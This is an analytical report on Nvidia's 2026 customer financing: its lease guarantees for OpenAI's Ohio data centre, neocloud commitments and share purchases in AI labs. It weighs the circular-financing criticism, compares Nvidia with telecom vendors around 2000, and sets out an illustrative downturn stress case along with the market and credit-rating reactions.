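Kress said in August that Nvidia would also provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of compute for a frontier lab other than OpenAI. Credit enhancement is anything that makes a borrower or tenant look safer, such as a guarantee. She did not name the lab or give an amount. She said the lab had already secured a lot of Nvidia compute without such help, so it is unlikely to be a young company like SSI.

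In Ohio, Nvidia guaranteed only parts of the rent and power payments. It did not guarantee the hardware, which would cost about $80 billion for two gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems.

By November, the maximum for all of Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion, up $9.5 billion from the previous quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The cap on the Ohio guarantees was still $105 billion, so the increase came from other projects, whose guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. The second lab could account for some of this, but so could further help for neoclouds.

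Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is reassuring about the small guarantees already in force, but it is no evidence about the Ohio site, because the lease there hasn't started and no one can default on it yet.

Kress also explained in November when support takes effect. Technopolis News understood her to mean that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way, and that it lapses if a project stalls earlier. Under the August 10-Q, the guarantee takes effect when each lease starts. Under either account, Nvidia would not have to pay rent for a site that SB Energy never built. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI must also have arranged its computers first, and the filing is the better guide on that point because Nvidia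 wrote it to describe the contract.

Kress said she was clarifying existing terms, not changing the policy. But she told analysts that Nvidia was carefully considering which companies it wanted to help, and that it took a lot of work to decide whether a customer's data centre was the right investment. Nvidia's total guarantees may therefore grow more slowly than they did in August, when a single agreement multiplied them by about 30.

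### The $500 billion financing plan

In August Nvidia announced partnerships with six investment firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) to set up "financing platforms" for AI labs' infrastructure. Kress said the platforms would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors.

At $60 billion per gigawatt for complete data centres, $500 billion would build a little over 8 gigawatts, and about $333 billion of it would go to Nvidia for hardware. If the money paid only for Nvidia's hardware, it would cover 12.5 gigawatts, slightly more than the 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments that Kress attributed to OpenAI.

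The plan could reduce the labs' need for Nvidia's own money. Pension funds, insurers and similar investors have far more capital than Nvidia, and they like assets that produce steady payments for many years. Kress argues to them that Nvidia's systems hold their value because almost any AI company can use them. If one lab stops paying, the owner can rent the machines to another. Investors who believe this can lend against the hardware and worry less about the lab's ability to pay.

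Nvidia's risk depends on who loses money first if the assumption behind the plan is wrong. If outside investors take those losses, the plan is closer to ordinary lending than to vendor financing. If Nvidia has to invest alongside them, guarantee the rent or promise to buy back the machines, it keeps some of the risk. Kress did not say what Nvidia would contribute.

According to its filing, Nvidia had put $3.3 billion into "infrastructure financiers" by 26 July, and its $25 billion of commitments to buy shares included more money for such companies. Nvidia did not name the financiers, so it is unclear whether they include the six firms' platforms. The amounts are far smaller than the $500 billion, most of which would have to come from investors who had not yet agreed to provide it.

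### Which promises are binding

Nvidia can abandon some of this support but not all of it. The August announcements combined signed contracts with options and hopes.

| Support | Amount | What Nvidia has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius | $4bn | Pay for the shares under the agreed purchases |
| Shares in IREN | Up to $2.1bn | Nothing, unless it chooses to buy |
| Neocloud capacity | $32bn in October | Pay for promised capacity that nobody else takes |
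| Leases Nvidia plans to hand over | $20bn in July | Pay the rent if no other company takes over |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5bn in July | Pay if the neocloud defaults |
| First 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio | Up to $105bn | Pay after certain defaults, once each lease has begun |
| Another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio | Not published | Nothing, unless it chooses to extend its support |
| Second lab, nearly 2 gigawatts | Not published | Unclear; Kress announced the support without its terms |
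| Financing platforms | Over $500bn from other investors | No published duty to provide this money |

The 2025 CoreWeave order has no separate row because it may be part of the $32 billion, and Nvidia does not list the neoclouds included in that total.

Nvidia could meet every obligation in the table and pay very little, if neoclouds find customers and tenants pay their rent. But the obligations are binding, so Nvidia can't cancel a guarantee if it changes its mind about the tenant. It was able to scale back its plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI because that plan was non-binding.

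### Headline totals that combine different sums

Several larger totals have circulated, and they are hard to compare because each one counts different things.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives the best-known total. Parekh breaks it down into up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of three items in Nvidia's July-quarter filing: $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of neocloud capacity and $20 billion of leases for other companies. About 60% of the total is the guarantee for the Ohio site of OpenAI, which is an AI lab, not a neocloud. Only about $46.5 billion was clearly for neoclouds, though that is still a lot for companies with little money of their own. It consists of the $36 billion for capacity, $3.5 billion of lease guarantees and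 the $7 billion of investments.

Shilov's report on the November results opens with a figure of $540 billion, which it describes as commitments to suppliers and customers. The figure equals $118 billion of guarantees, $32 billion of neocloud commitments and $390 billion of supply commitments. The supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion in one quarter according to secwatch.observer, are what Nvidia expects to spend on memory, manufacturing capacity and other things it needs to make its products. They do not finance customers, so the $540 billion is not a total for customer support.

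Supply commitments are risky because Nvidia could end up with parts for machines that nobody orders. But in these agreements Nvidia is the buyer, and it pays companies such as memory makers. Excluding the $390 billion in supply commitments from the $540 billion total leaves $150 billion that Nvidia has promised on its customers' behalf.

BloombergNEF, a research company, studied more than 2,000 transactions and counted at least $198 billion of direct credit support from Nvidia to data centre developers (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Has Put $198 Billion Behind the AI Data-Center Boom*). That is $48 billion more than Nvidia's guarantees and neocloud commitments combined. The $20 billion of leases that Nvidia plans to hand over would explain less than half of the difference, so BloombergNEF probably used a wider definition of support or included deals that Nvidia reports elsewhere in its accounts.

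## Whether the investments create the demand for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's critics say it is partly paying for its own growth. When Nvidia gives money or credit to companies that buy its chips, its revenue overstates what those companies would buy with their own money. Nvidia replies that it can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. Nobody has published a figure for the sales that depend on Nvidia's support, but the company's accounts and forecasts allow some rough estimates.

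### The critics and their argument

Most critics make a weaker claim. Kahn wrote in September 2025 that circular deals might give investors an inflated idea of the demand for AI, but that they seemed to drive a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue. Goldberg, the Seaport analyst, called the deals emblematic of "bubble-like behavior". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote that Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI would "clearly fuel 'circular' concerns", which is a prediction about other investors rather than an accusation.

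James Kisner of Water Tower Research, an equity research firm, came closest to making the full charge. Osmonbekov quoted him in November 2026 as saying that a "really cynical" person could accuse Nvidia of "just generating their own demand". He also thought that Nvidia could afford the investments and had good reason to continue because the stock market had rewarded it for them.

Bill Birmingham, a managing director at Rex Financial, thinks investors already count on Nvidia's support to produce sales. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site was $105 billion, after reports of up to $250 billion. Birmingham wrote in a note that investors took the smaller figure to mean "less demand and not less risk" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). This is his interpretation of market prices, which many other things also affect.

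The critics' points make a stronger argument together than separately. A lab or neocloud with weak credit can't order billions of dollars of hardware by itself. Nvidia buys some of its shares, which brings in cash and reassures lenders. The customer then borrows several times what Nvidia invested and spends much of it on Nvidia's systems. Investors see Nvidia's revenue rise, take this as proof that demand for AI is growing, and put more money into the labs. Nvidia also has more cash to invest in the next customer. Nobody finds out how much these customers would buy without Nvidia's help.

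Kahn reports that by September 2025 the neocloud CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs for about $7.5 billion, and that Nvidia's 7% stake in the company was worth about $3 billion. Kahn concluded that all the money Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave had come back as revenue. But CoreWeave spent two and a half times the value of that stake, so most of the money for the chips came from elsewhere. The critics' case therefore depends on whether Nvidia's backing attracted the rest. Kahn reports that the backing let CoreWeave and OpenAI borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. That benefit was limited, since investors were demanding more than 15% from CoreWeave by October 2026.

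Lambda, another neocloud, is a clearer example. It bought Nvidia chips with loans secured on the chips. In the summer of 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent about 10,000 of them back for $1.3 billion over four years, or $130,000 per chip. CoreWeave's older chips had cost about $30,000 each, although rent also has to cover servers, electricity and buildings. Nvidia's rent therefore helped Lambda pay for chips that Nvidia had sold it. But the contract was worth only about $325 million a year, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue.

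Recent growth gives the critics some better evidence. Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises rose 195% in the year to the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Given the total for data centres, this implies that sales to hyperscale customers grew by about 71%. The faster-growing group, which includes the neoclouds Nvidia supports, accounted for about $31 billion of the $59 billion increase in Nvidia's quarterly revenue. The critics would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if governments and ordinary companies were starting to buy AI systems. Nvidia does not separate their purchases from those of the neoclouds.

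### Nvidia's $58.1 billion of share purchases

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier. That was about 20% of its revenue for those nine months.

| Period | Shares bought | Revenue | Purchases as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of fiscal 2026 | $4.95bn | $147.8bn | 3% |
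| First quarter of fiscal 2027 | $26.6bn | $81.6bn | 33% |
| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | $15.8bn | $96.2bn | 16% |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | $15.7bn | $115.8bn | 14% |
| First nine months of fiscal 2027 | $58.1bn | $293.6bn | 20% |

The $58.1 billion total is consistent with Nvidia's cash-flow statement for the first half, which lists $42.4 billion of share purchases. The statement lists $21.8 billion of bond purchases separately, so the total should not include bonds. The total also does not subtract share sales, which were $7.2 billion in the first half.

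Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that in fiscal 2026 Nvidia bought $40.6 billion of marketable securities and $17.5 billion of securities in private companies. These also total $58.1 billion, but that is a coincidence. They cover the year to January 2026, and the $40.6 billion probably includes a lot of bonds, since Nvidia ended that year with $39.1 billion of marketable debt and only $17.7 billion of listed shares.

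The fiscal 2026 figures suggest that the surge began before 2026. Nvidia bought $17.5 billion of private securities that fiscal year but had spent $4.95 billion on shares of any kind in the first nine months. If the private securities were all shares, it bought at least $12.5 billion of them in the last three months. The comparison between the two nine-month periods leaves out that quarter, so the increase looks more sudden than it was.

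Nvidia's investment purchases fell by 41% between the first and third quarters of fiscal 2027, while its revenue rose by 42%. This is weak evidence against the claim that the investments create the demand, because a lab can take months to spend an investment. Some of the third quarter's sales may have come from money that Nvidia paid out in the first.

### Why 20% is not the share of sales that Nvidia funded

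Some of the $58.1 billion went to Nvidia's suppliers, and Kress told analysts in November that suppliers might need more "assistance in terms of capital". But customers probably got most of the money. Nvidia reported $31.0 billion of net additions to its private holdings for the first half in its August 10-Q, and the labs it had funded were mostly private companies. That leaves about $11 billion of the first-half purchases for everything else, including listed neoclouds and suppliers.

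Customers also spend some of the money on things other than Nvidia's products, such as salaries, electricity and rival chips. An earlier illustration for SSI assumed that a lab spends 70% of an investment on compute and that 60% of that spending reaches Nvidia. At those rates, about $24 billion of the $58.1 billion would reach Nvidia, or 8% of its nine-month revenue. Part of that would arrive after the nine months ended.

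But Nvidia's investments can help customers buy far more than the invested money alone would pay for. Kahn cites a NewStreet Research estimate that each $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring $35 billion of GPU purchases or lease payments. At that ratio, $58.1 billion of investments would correspond to about $203 billion of sales, or 69% of nine-month revenue.

The NewStreet estimate doesn't measure how much demand Nvidia's investments create, because it describes the sales that would accompany an investment, not the sales it would cause. It also seems to be based on the terms of the abandoned OpenAI plan, under which Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion for each gigawatt of its hardware. OpenAI would have needed most of the $35 billion from other sources, and might have found the money without Nvidia.

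The $58.1 billion total also leaves out guarantees, including the one behind the Ohio site. That site could bring Nvidia about $170 billion of hardware sales when SB Energy and OpenAI first fill it. So the 20% ratio is not an estimate of the sales Nvidia funded or an upper limit on the sales it made possible. It does show that the practice is about six times as large relative to revenue as it was when Kahn described its effect as small.

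### Nvidia's reply that it can't make enough

Kress raised the criticism herself in August. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). "We see it differently." She argued that the labs have plenty of customers and that a lack of compute is holding them back.

She also gave Nvidia's first forecast for a full year ahead. Customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. This was still far above the 44% analysts had expected, Gerut reported. In November Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

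Nvidia has made this argument for at least a year. In its November results, Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out". On the call that month, Arya of Bank of America asked how much of a $3 trillion to $4 trillion build-out would need vendor financing. Huang said that financing was up to the customers and that their cash flow was paying for much of the spending. VectorShift's summary of the call includes no figure in his answer.

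The hyperscalers are clearly large enough to buy Nvidia's chips without investment from Nvidia. They accounted for $151.9 billion, or 52%, of Nvidia's revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. Kress expected the five largest to make nearly $800 billion of capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

Some of the hyperscalers' demand still comes from labs that depend on investors. Kress also cited more than $2 trillion of orders that cloud companies had yet to fill. Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, much of it from cloud companies, so labs probably account for a large part of that backlog. If the labs ran out of money, the hyperscalers would eventually need fewer chips too.

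Nvidia's recent results fit the claim of a shortage. In August it forecast third-quarter revenue of $108 billion, give or take 2%, and it reported $115.8 billion. Extra supply would not have raised sales if weak demand had been limiting them. Nvidia has also been raising prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory, according to Birmingham. A company with too few buyers would struggle to do this. Birmingham considered the increases dangerous because nobody yet knows what return customers will earn on AI.

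Two other facts make a severe shortage seem less likely. First, customers owed Nvidia 64% more in July than in January, while quarterly revenue had grown by 41%. Kress said customers were taking longer to pay because Nvidia had extended terms for large purchases by certain investment-grade customers. A seller with more orders than it can fill would not normally need to offer easier terms, though Nvidia may have wanted to secure orders that it would ship over several quarters. Second, the expected doubling of demand is based on customers' forecasts, not binding orders, and customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need.

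Rasgon asked Huang in August what the forecast would be without supply limits. Huang replied, "A lot higher," but didn't give a number. The shortage seems real, but its size is uncertain because Nvidia is the main source of information about it.

### What a shortage would mean for the criticism

Suppose Halden can make 100 machines this year and customers have ordered 110. Halden then invests in Osier, which orders another ten. Orders rise to 120, but Halden still sells 100. If Osier gets its ten, other customers get ten fewer.

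In a shortage like this, Nvidia's investments affect who gets its chips more than how many it sells. A young lab may get systems that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft or a bank. That matters to the lab and its competitors, but it does not make Nvidia's current revenue less real. Most of the sales that Nvidia funded this year were not additional, because other customers would have bought the chips.

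This weakens one of Nvidia's other arguments. Kress defended the investments partly by pointing to "the business they create for us". While Nvidia is short of supply, the investments can't create much extra business, except by letting it charge more. She would have to be referring to business in later years, or to sales that Nvidia might otherwise lose to rival chips once it had enough supply to meet demand.

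The effect of the investments also depends on what is in short supply. Huang said that Nvidia's entire supply chain was under strain, and separately that customers now have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. If memory is the main limit, Nvidia can raise its sales by helping memory makers expand, but not by giving labs more money to spend. If finished data centres are the main limit, its guarantees for sites could lead to sales that would not otherwise happen, and the critics would be partly right despite the shortage.

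The shortage may also end before the largest deals produce any sales. Kress expected it to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028, but the first phase of the Ohio site should open in fiscal 2029. Nvidia has been signing huge contracts for more supply, which may help end the shortage by then. The reply is therefore much stronger for the shares Nvidia bought in 2026 than for its $105 billion guarantee.

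### The labs expected to bring a quarter of sales

On the August call, Kress forecast that roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028 would come from labs it supports with its own balance sheet, according to FactSet. Gerut calculated that 70% growth implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion, so a quarter would be about $174 billion. At the newer forecast of 75% growth, that quarter would be about $185 billion, if the share stayed the same.

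This figure is probably higher than the lab sales that Nvidia's support will create. Kress seems to have counted all the demand from these labs, including what they would buy without help. She said one of them had already secured a substantial amount of Nvidia compute on its own.

However, the estimate may be too low for all customers combined, because it covers labs and does not appear to include neoclouds that serve other users. Kress said the remaining compute would go to investment-grade customers "or those that are backed by one". Nvidia is investment-grade, so this could include a neocloud that relies on Nvidia's promise to rent its unsold machines.

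The forecast can be compared with the shortage, using only figures from the August call. The table sets revenue in fiscal 2027 at 100.

| Fiscal 2028, with fiscal 2027 revenue as 100 | Amount |
|---|---|
| What customers say they want | 200 |
| What Nvidia expects to supply | 170 |
| Demand that Nvidia can't meet | 30 |
| Sales to the labs it supports, at a quarter of 170 | 42.5 |

If these labs bought nothing, Nvidia could offer their 42.5 of hardware to the customers it had been turning away, but those customers want only 30. Its sales would fall to 157.5, and its growth would be 57.5% instead of 70%. Even on Nvidia's own figures, unmet demand from other buyers is too small to replace all of the supported labs' purchases.

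The result could be worse for Nvidia, because the unmet demand may also come from the same labs. If all of it did, no other buyers would take their place. Sales would be lower by the full 42.5, and Nvidia would grow by 27.5%.

These are extreme cases, since the labs would not stop buying if Nvidia stopped helping. If they bought half as much, sales to them would fall by about 21, and other customers could take all of that hardware if they accounted for at least 21 of the 30 in unmet demand. Nvidia would then lose no sales in fiscal 2028. The reply about supply therefore holds for most of next year's revenue, as long as customers want as much as they say they do. If their forecasts are about 18% too high, the shortage disappears, and any drop in the labs' purchases would directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

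### The comparison with telecom equipment makers

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, Nortel and Cisco, which lent telecom companies money to buy network equipment around 2000. Kahn reports that just before the crash in 2001, Cisco's and Nortel's customer financing exceeded 10% of their annual revenue. For the five largest equipment makers together, such financing exceeded 123% of their combined earnings.

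Nvidia now looks more exposed relative to revenue than Cisco or Nortel did. The closest equivalent to their outstanding loans is the value of all the shares Nvidia holds, about $98.9 billion on 26 July. That is 23% of the roughly $424 billion in revenue that Nvidia expects for fiscal 2027. This comparison slightly overstates Nvidia's exposure, because the $98.9 billion includes stakes in suppliers and gains from rising share prices.

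Nvidia looks much safer when the same shares are measured against profit. They equal about 38% of a year's net income at the third quarter's rate, compared with 123% for the telecom makers, whose profits could not cover their customer financing. Adding Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of neocloud commitments, most of which it may never have to pay, would raise its figure to about 95%.

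The form of the support also affects how closely it is tied to sales. A telecom maker lent customers money to buy its own equipment, so each loan paid directly for sales. A lab that sells shares to Nvidia can spend the money on salaries or Google's chips. It also doesn't have to repay the investment as it would a loan, so it can survive longer without making a profit, and any artificial demand may take longer to become obvious. Nvidia's guarantees are closer to the telecom loans, since they support particular sites and, in Ohio, come with a promise to use Nvidia's systems.

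The telecom failures show why sales figures alone can be misleading. Equipment makers' sales looked healthy until customers that had built too much network capacity went bankrupt. Kahn writes that networking equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade.

The best argument against the comparison is that people are using Nvidia's chips. In August Kress said that every cloud Nvidia serves was using all of its Nvidia compute, while much of the telecom equipment had far too little traffic to carry. An idle network suggests that financing has exceeded demand, and there is no comparable sign for AI chips at the moment. This could change as more capacity opens, because the machines that arrive in 2028 may not be fully used.

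Full use of the chips also doesn't prove that their users can cover their own costs. A lab might keep every machine busy training models and pay the rent entirely with investors' money. But most of that money comes from investors other than Nvidia. According to Kress, AI companies raised more than $400 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, and the $31.0 billion that Nvidia added to its private holdings equals less than 8% of that. If these other investors are paying for more AI compute than its users will ever support, Nvidia is encouraging them to do so.

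## What Nvidia could lose if spending on AI falls

Nvidia's support for its customers could make a downturn worse even if all of today's demand for its chips is real. James Kisner, the Water Tower Research analyst, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" because, if AI spending falters, it could sell fewer chips while the companies it has invested in lose value. Nvidia's guarantees add a third exposure, because customers are most likely to miss payments in that same downturn.

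If spending on AI falls, Nvidia could lose chip sales at the same time as its shares in other companies lose value. Someone who keeps all their savings in their employer's shares takes a similar risk, because they can lose their job and their savings in the same month. If Nvidia had spent the $58.1 billion on government bonds instead of shares, the bonds would probably keep most of their value while chip sales fell.

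### How the losses could combine

OpenAI alone could cause all three kinds of loss. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI would probably cut its plans for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, and its shares, in which Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, would lose much of their value. If OpenAI then stopped paying rent in Ohio, Nvidia would have to pay under its guarantee, which is capped at $105 billion.

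Nvidia can't lose more cash on shares than it paid for them, but it can report a larger loss. Suppose it bought shares for $10 billion and later raised their value in its accounts to $25 billion. If the shares then became worthless, Nvidia would report a $25 billion loss.

The limit also assumes that Nvidia doesn't invest more to rescue a struggling lab. Nvidia could decide to put in another $5 billion to avoid paying a much larger guarantee and losing years of orders. An investor that doesn't sell chips would have less reason to put in more money.

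The cost of a guarantee depends on the contract. The Ohio guarantee shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, so a default in the fifteenth year of a lease would cost Nvidia much less than one in the second. The cost also depends on whether Nvidia would cover missed rent as it came due or have to pay off the rest of a lease at once. Under its promises to neoclouds, Nvidia can use the capacity it pays for, which would still be worth something in a downturn, though probably less than the agreed price.

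No contract limits how far sales can fall. Customers can stop ordering new systems, but Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments. Kress said the supply agreements run through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

Nvidia's chip sales could fall without losses on its stakes and guarantees. If labs learned to get the same results from half as many chips, Nvidia would sell less, but the labs would save money and their shares could rise. Nvidia might also lose on its stakes and guarantees but keep most of its sales. 鲍, in *市场“用脚投票”！给OpenAI担保2500亿美元，英伟达市值应声蒸发2500亿美元*, points out that the industry's circular financing depends on labs like OpenAI and Anthropic being able to pay, which would become doubtful if open models kept taking their customers. People running the open models would still need chips. Kisner's argument is strongest if people want less AI or investors stop paying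 for it.

### An invented bad year

This stress case applies invented falls to Nvidia's real figures. It is not a forecast, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Revenue halves from the $424 billion expected for fiscal 2027 to $212 billion, slightly less than in fiscal 2026. Gross margin falls to 65%, and operating expenses stay at the third quarter's rate of about $37 billion a year.
- Suppliers deliver the $390 billion of goods and services evenly over four years. Nvidia can't cancel any of it and writes off what it doesn't need.
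- Nvidia's shares in other companies start at $125 billion and lose 60% of their value. The starting figure is July's $98.9 billion plus later purchases and gains, including the $10 billion of Anthropic shares.
- All of Nvidia's guarantees, neocloud commitments and leases intended for other companies are in force at the same time. They total $170 billion, and Nvidia ends up paying half. It deducts the full $85 billion from profit immediately but pays it over the lives of the contracts.

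| | Effect on profit before tax | Cash during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income on halved sales | +$101bn | +$101bn |
| Supplies Nvidia doesn't need | −$23bn | −$23bn |
| Fall in the value of shares | −$75bn | none |
| Guarantees and other promises | −$85bn | −$8bn |
| Tax at 16.5% | not included | −$13bn |
| Total | −$82bn | +$57bn |

Nvidia would report a loss of $82 billion before tax. Without the shares and promises, it would make a profit of $78 billion, so they account for $160 billion of the fall in profit.

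In the stress case, Nvidia would still bring in more cash than it spent. Its free cash flow, which was running at about $194 billion a year in the quarter to April, would drop by about 70%, mainly because of lost sales. The drop could be larger, since the estimate leaves out spending on buildings and equipment and assumes that customers pay their bills on time.

If half the customers covered by Nvidia's guarantees and other promises failed, Nvidia would pay $8 billion that year, because the payments would be gradual. If all of them failed, it would pay about $16 billion. But if Nvidia had to pay the whole $85 billion at once, it would spend $20 billion more than it brought in that year. The effect on Nvidia's cash therefore depends more on whether the contracts let it pay gradually than on whether half or all of these customers fail.

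The case is too harsh for a downturn in 2027, because the first Ohio lease is not expected to begin until fiscal 2029. Without the Ohio guarantee, the loss would be about $30 billion instead of $82 billion. In a milder downturn, where revenue fell by 25%, gross margin dropped to 70%, the shares lost 30% and Nvidia had to pay a quarter of what it has promised, it would still make about $103 billion before tax.

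### Gains and losses on shares so far

Nvidia has made money on its shares in every quarter of fiscal 2027 so far, but less each time.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Net gain on shares | Operating income | Gain as a share of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $15.9bn | $53.5bn | 30% |
| Second | About $7bn (estimate) | $63.7bn | 11% |
| Third | $1.8bn | $77.5bn | 2% |

Nvidia's gain on shares in the second quarter was an estimated $7 billion before tax. The estimate is based on the difference between its net income of $59.7 billion and its adjusted net income of $54.0 billion, which leaves out such gains.

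Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia's net gain of $1.8 billion in the third quarter included a $1 billion loss on private holdings, so Nvidia must have gained about $2.8 billion on its other shares. Its revenue grew by 20% in the same quarter, which shows that its private holdings can lose value even when chip sales are growing fast.

The gains for the three quarters total about $25 billion. The $75 billion loss in the stress case would be three times as large.

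Some of that loss might not appear in Nvidia's accounts right away. Listed neoclouds' shares would fall immediately, but a private lab with enough cash might delay raising money to avoid selling shares at a lower price, which would leave Nvidia without a new price for valuing its stake. Nvidia would still have to write down a stake that had clearly lost value, but deciding when that had happened would involve judgement. Its private stakes could therefore be worth less than its accounts suggested in the early months of a downturn.

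### Are the investments small beside Nvidia's cash flow?

Kress has called Nvidia's lab investments a small fraction of its free cash flow. Huang told CNBC in August that the investments would produce "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low", Axios reported.

If Huang meant the risk to Nvidia's survival, the stress case mostly supports him. Even after losing half its revenue, Nvidia would have cash left over unless its promises all came due at once. It would then be $20 billion short, which is less than the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders in the third quarter alone, and it could save money by stopping those payments.

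But Kress's comparison uses cash flow from a boom. The nearly $50 billion invested in labs is about 25% of a year's free cash flow at the April quarter's rate, and almost 90% of the cash Nvidia would bring in during the stress year. The comparison also leaves out the guarantees, which cost Nvidia nothing as long as customers keep paying.

The risk to shareholders is not low. Nvidia's investments have increased exposure to the AI boom for all of its shareholders, including those who already thought they had enough. Shareholders who want more can buy shares in listed AI companies themselves.

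### Who would take over the machines?

Nvidia's other reply is that if a lab stops paying, the owner of the machines can rent them to someone else.

This is a good answer if one lab fails while others grow. Other customers would probably take over the failed lab's machines quickly and at a good price if cloud providers were still using all their Nvidia compute, as Kress said they were in August.

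That argument is much less convincing if the whole sector shrinks. Rival labs would also struggle to raise money, and neoclouds would be looking for tenants. Hyperscalers could afford the machines, but they also rent capacity to labs, so they might have plenty of spare machines already.

Ordinary companies and governments are the more likely customers, since they can pay from profits or taxes. Lower rents would also help, because a hospital or a small company might start projects it can't afford now. But a data centre's owner would still have to repay loans that were based on the old rents. Even if all its machines were rented, lenders could lose money, or Nvidia could have to make up part of the difference.

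It would also be hard to find new users for the Ohio site if other sites were losing users at the same time. Its planned 4.25 gigawatts is more than half of the 8 gigawatts that all of Nvidia's neocloud partners expected to have by the end of 2026. With limited exceptions, the site will host only Nvidia's systems, so a company that wanted to install TPUs there could not simply replace OpenAI.

Nvidia could also lose sales when machines move to new users. Suppose the invented lab Osier fails and its provider, Brightwater, rents a bank 1,000 of the machines Osier had been using. The bank had been about to order 1,000 new ones from the chip maker, Halden. Brightwater can keep paying its lenders, and Halden may avoid paying on a guarantee, but Halden loses the bank's order.

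Redeployment therefore protects the lenders better than it protects Nvidia. It helps Nvidia most when the new users would not otherwise have bought chips, or when new chips are scarce, which they probably would not be in a downturn.

### The market's reaction on 27 July 2026

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 5% on 27 July, to $196.51, according to Caixin's *英伟达CDS暴涨 AI基建循环融资引债市担忧* (2026). The company lost about $250 billion of market value, and Apple overtook it as the world's most valuable company.

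Insuring Nvidia's debt also became more expensive. Investors can insure it with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay what it owes. The price of a five-year contract rose in one day to a record 82 basis points, or 0.82% of the insured debt a year, Stan reported in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt would cost $82,000 a year, up from about $68,000 before the rise.

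The perceived risk was still fairly small. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, which is a common assumption, 82 basis points implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year. Investors probably expected a lower risk than that, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking on the risk. Insuring Oracle's debt cost 215 basis points on the same day, according to 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026).

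The press linked the reaction to reports that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio project. Nvidia was also reportedly considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Stan also listed an AI initiative with South Korea's SK Group. Nvidia valued the initiative at more than $500 billion.

The SSI investment is unlikely to have caused Nvidia's loss in market value that day. Axios covered the investment separately from the market reaction, and the reported $5 billion equals 2% of the value lost.

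The fall also doesn't measure how much investors expected the guarantee to cost, because they were reportedly facing a Federal Reserve meeting, results from several large technology companies and rising interest rates at the same time. The cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom had also reached records in the preceding days. Some of the pressure on Nvidia therefore came from wider worries about AI spending.

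Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, responded to the reports by mocking the idea that Nvidia had to guarantee two-thirds of the cost of the chips it was selling. Wallstreetcn's *英伟达的AI账本* (2026) also reported that Aleksandar Tomic, an associate dean at Boston College, had compared the situation to the dot-com bubble in 1999.

Chanos was criticising a proposal that Nvidia did not sign. The smaller guarantee it signed in August doesn't cover the chips.

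### Credit ratings and the change of chief executive

Some credit investors feared that deals like these would hurt companies' credit ratings. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, told reporters in July that opaque and off-balance-sheet AI deals could lead to downgrades. A lower rating for Nvidia would also matter to its customers, because the value of its guarantees depends on its ability to pay.

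Moody's did not share that concern at first. In mid-August, about three weeks after the market reaction, it confirmed Nvidia's Aa1 rating, the second highest on its scale, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认英伟达Aa1评级 展望积极* (2026). The outlook was positive, which means an upgrade was more likely than a downgrade.

Moody's kept Nvidia's credit rating but lowered the outlook to stable after Huang resigned on 12 November. The board's chair said the resignation followed the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with Nvidia's code of conduct, Kerravala reported. El Imparcial's *Moody’s cambia a estable la perspectiva crediticia de Nvidia* (2026) reported that the agency was concerned about the lack of a formal succession plan and uncertainty over Nvidia's strategy and financial policies. Moody's thought an upgrade was unlikely in the next 12 to 18 months, according to El Financiero's *Nvidia pierde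 perspectiva positiva en su calificación crediticia tras salida de Huang* (2026).

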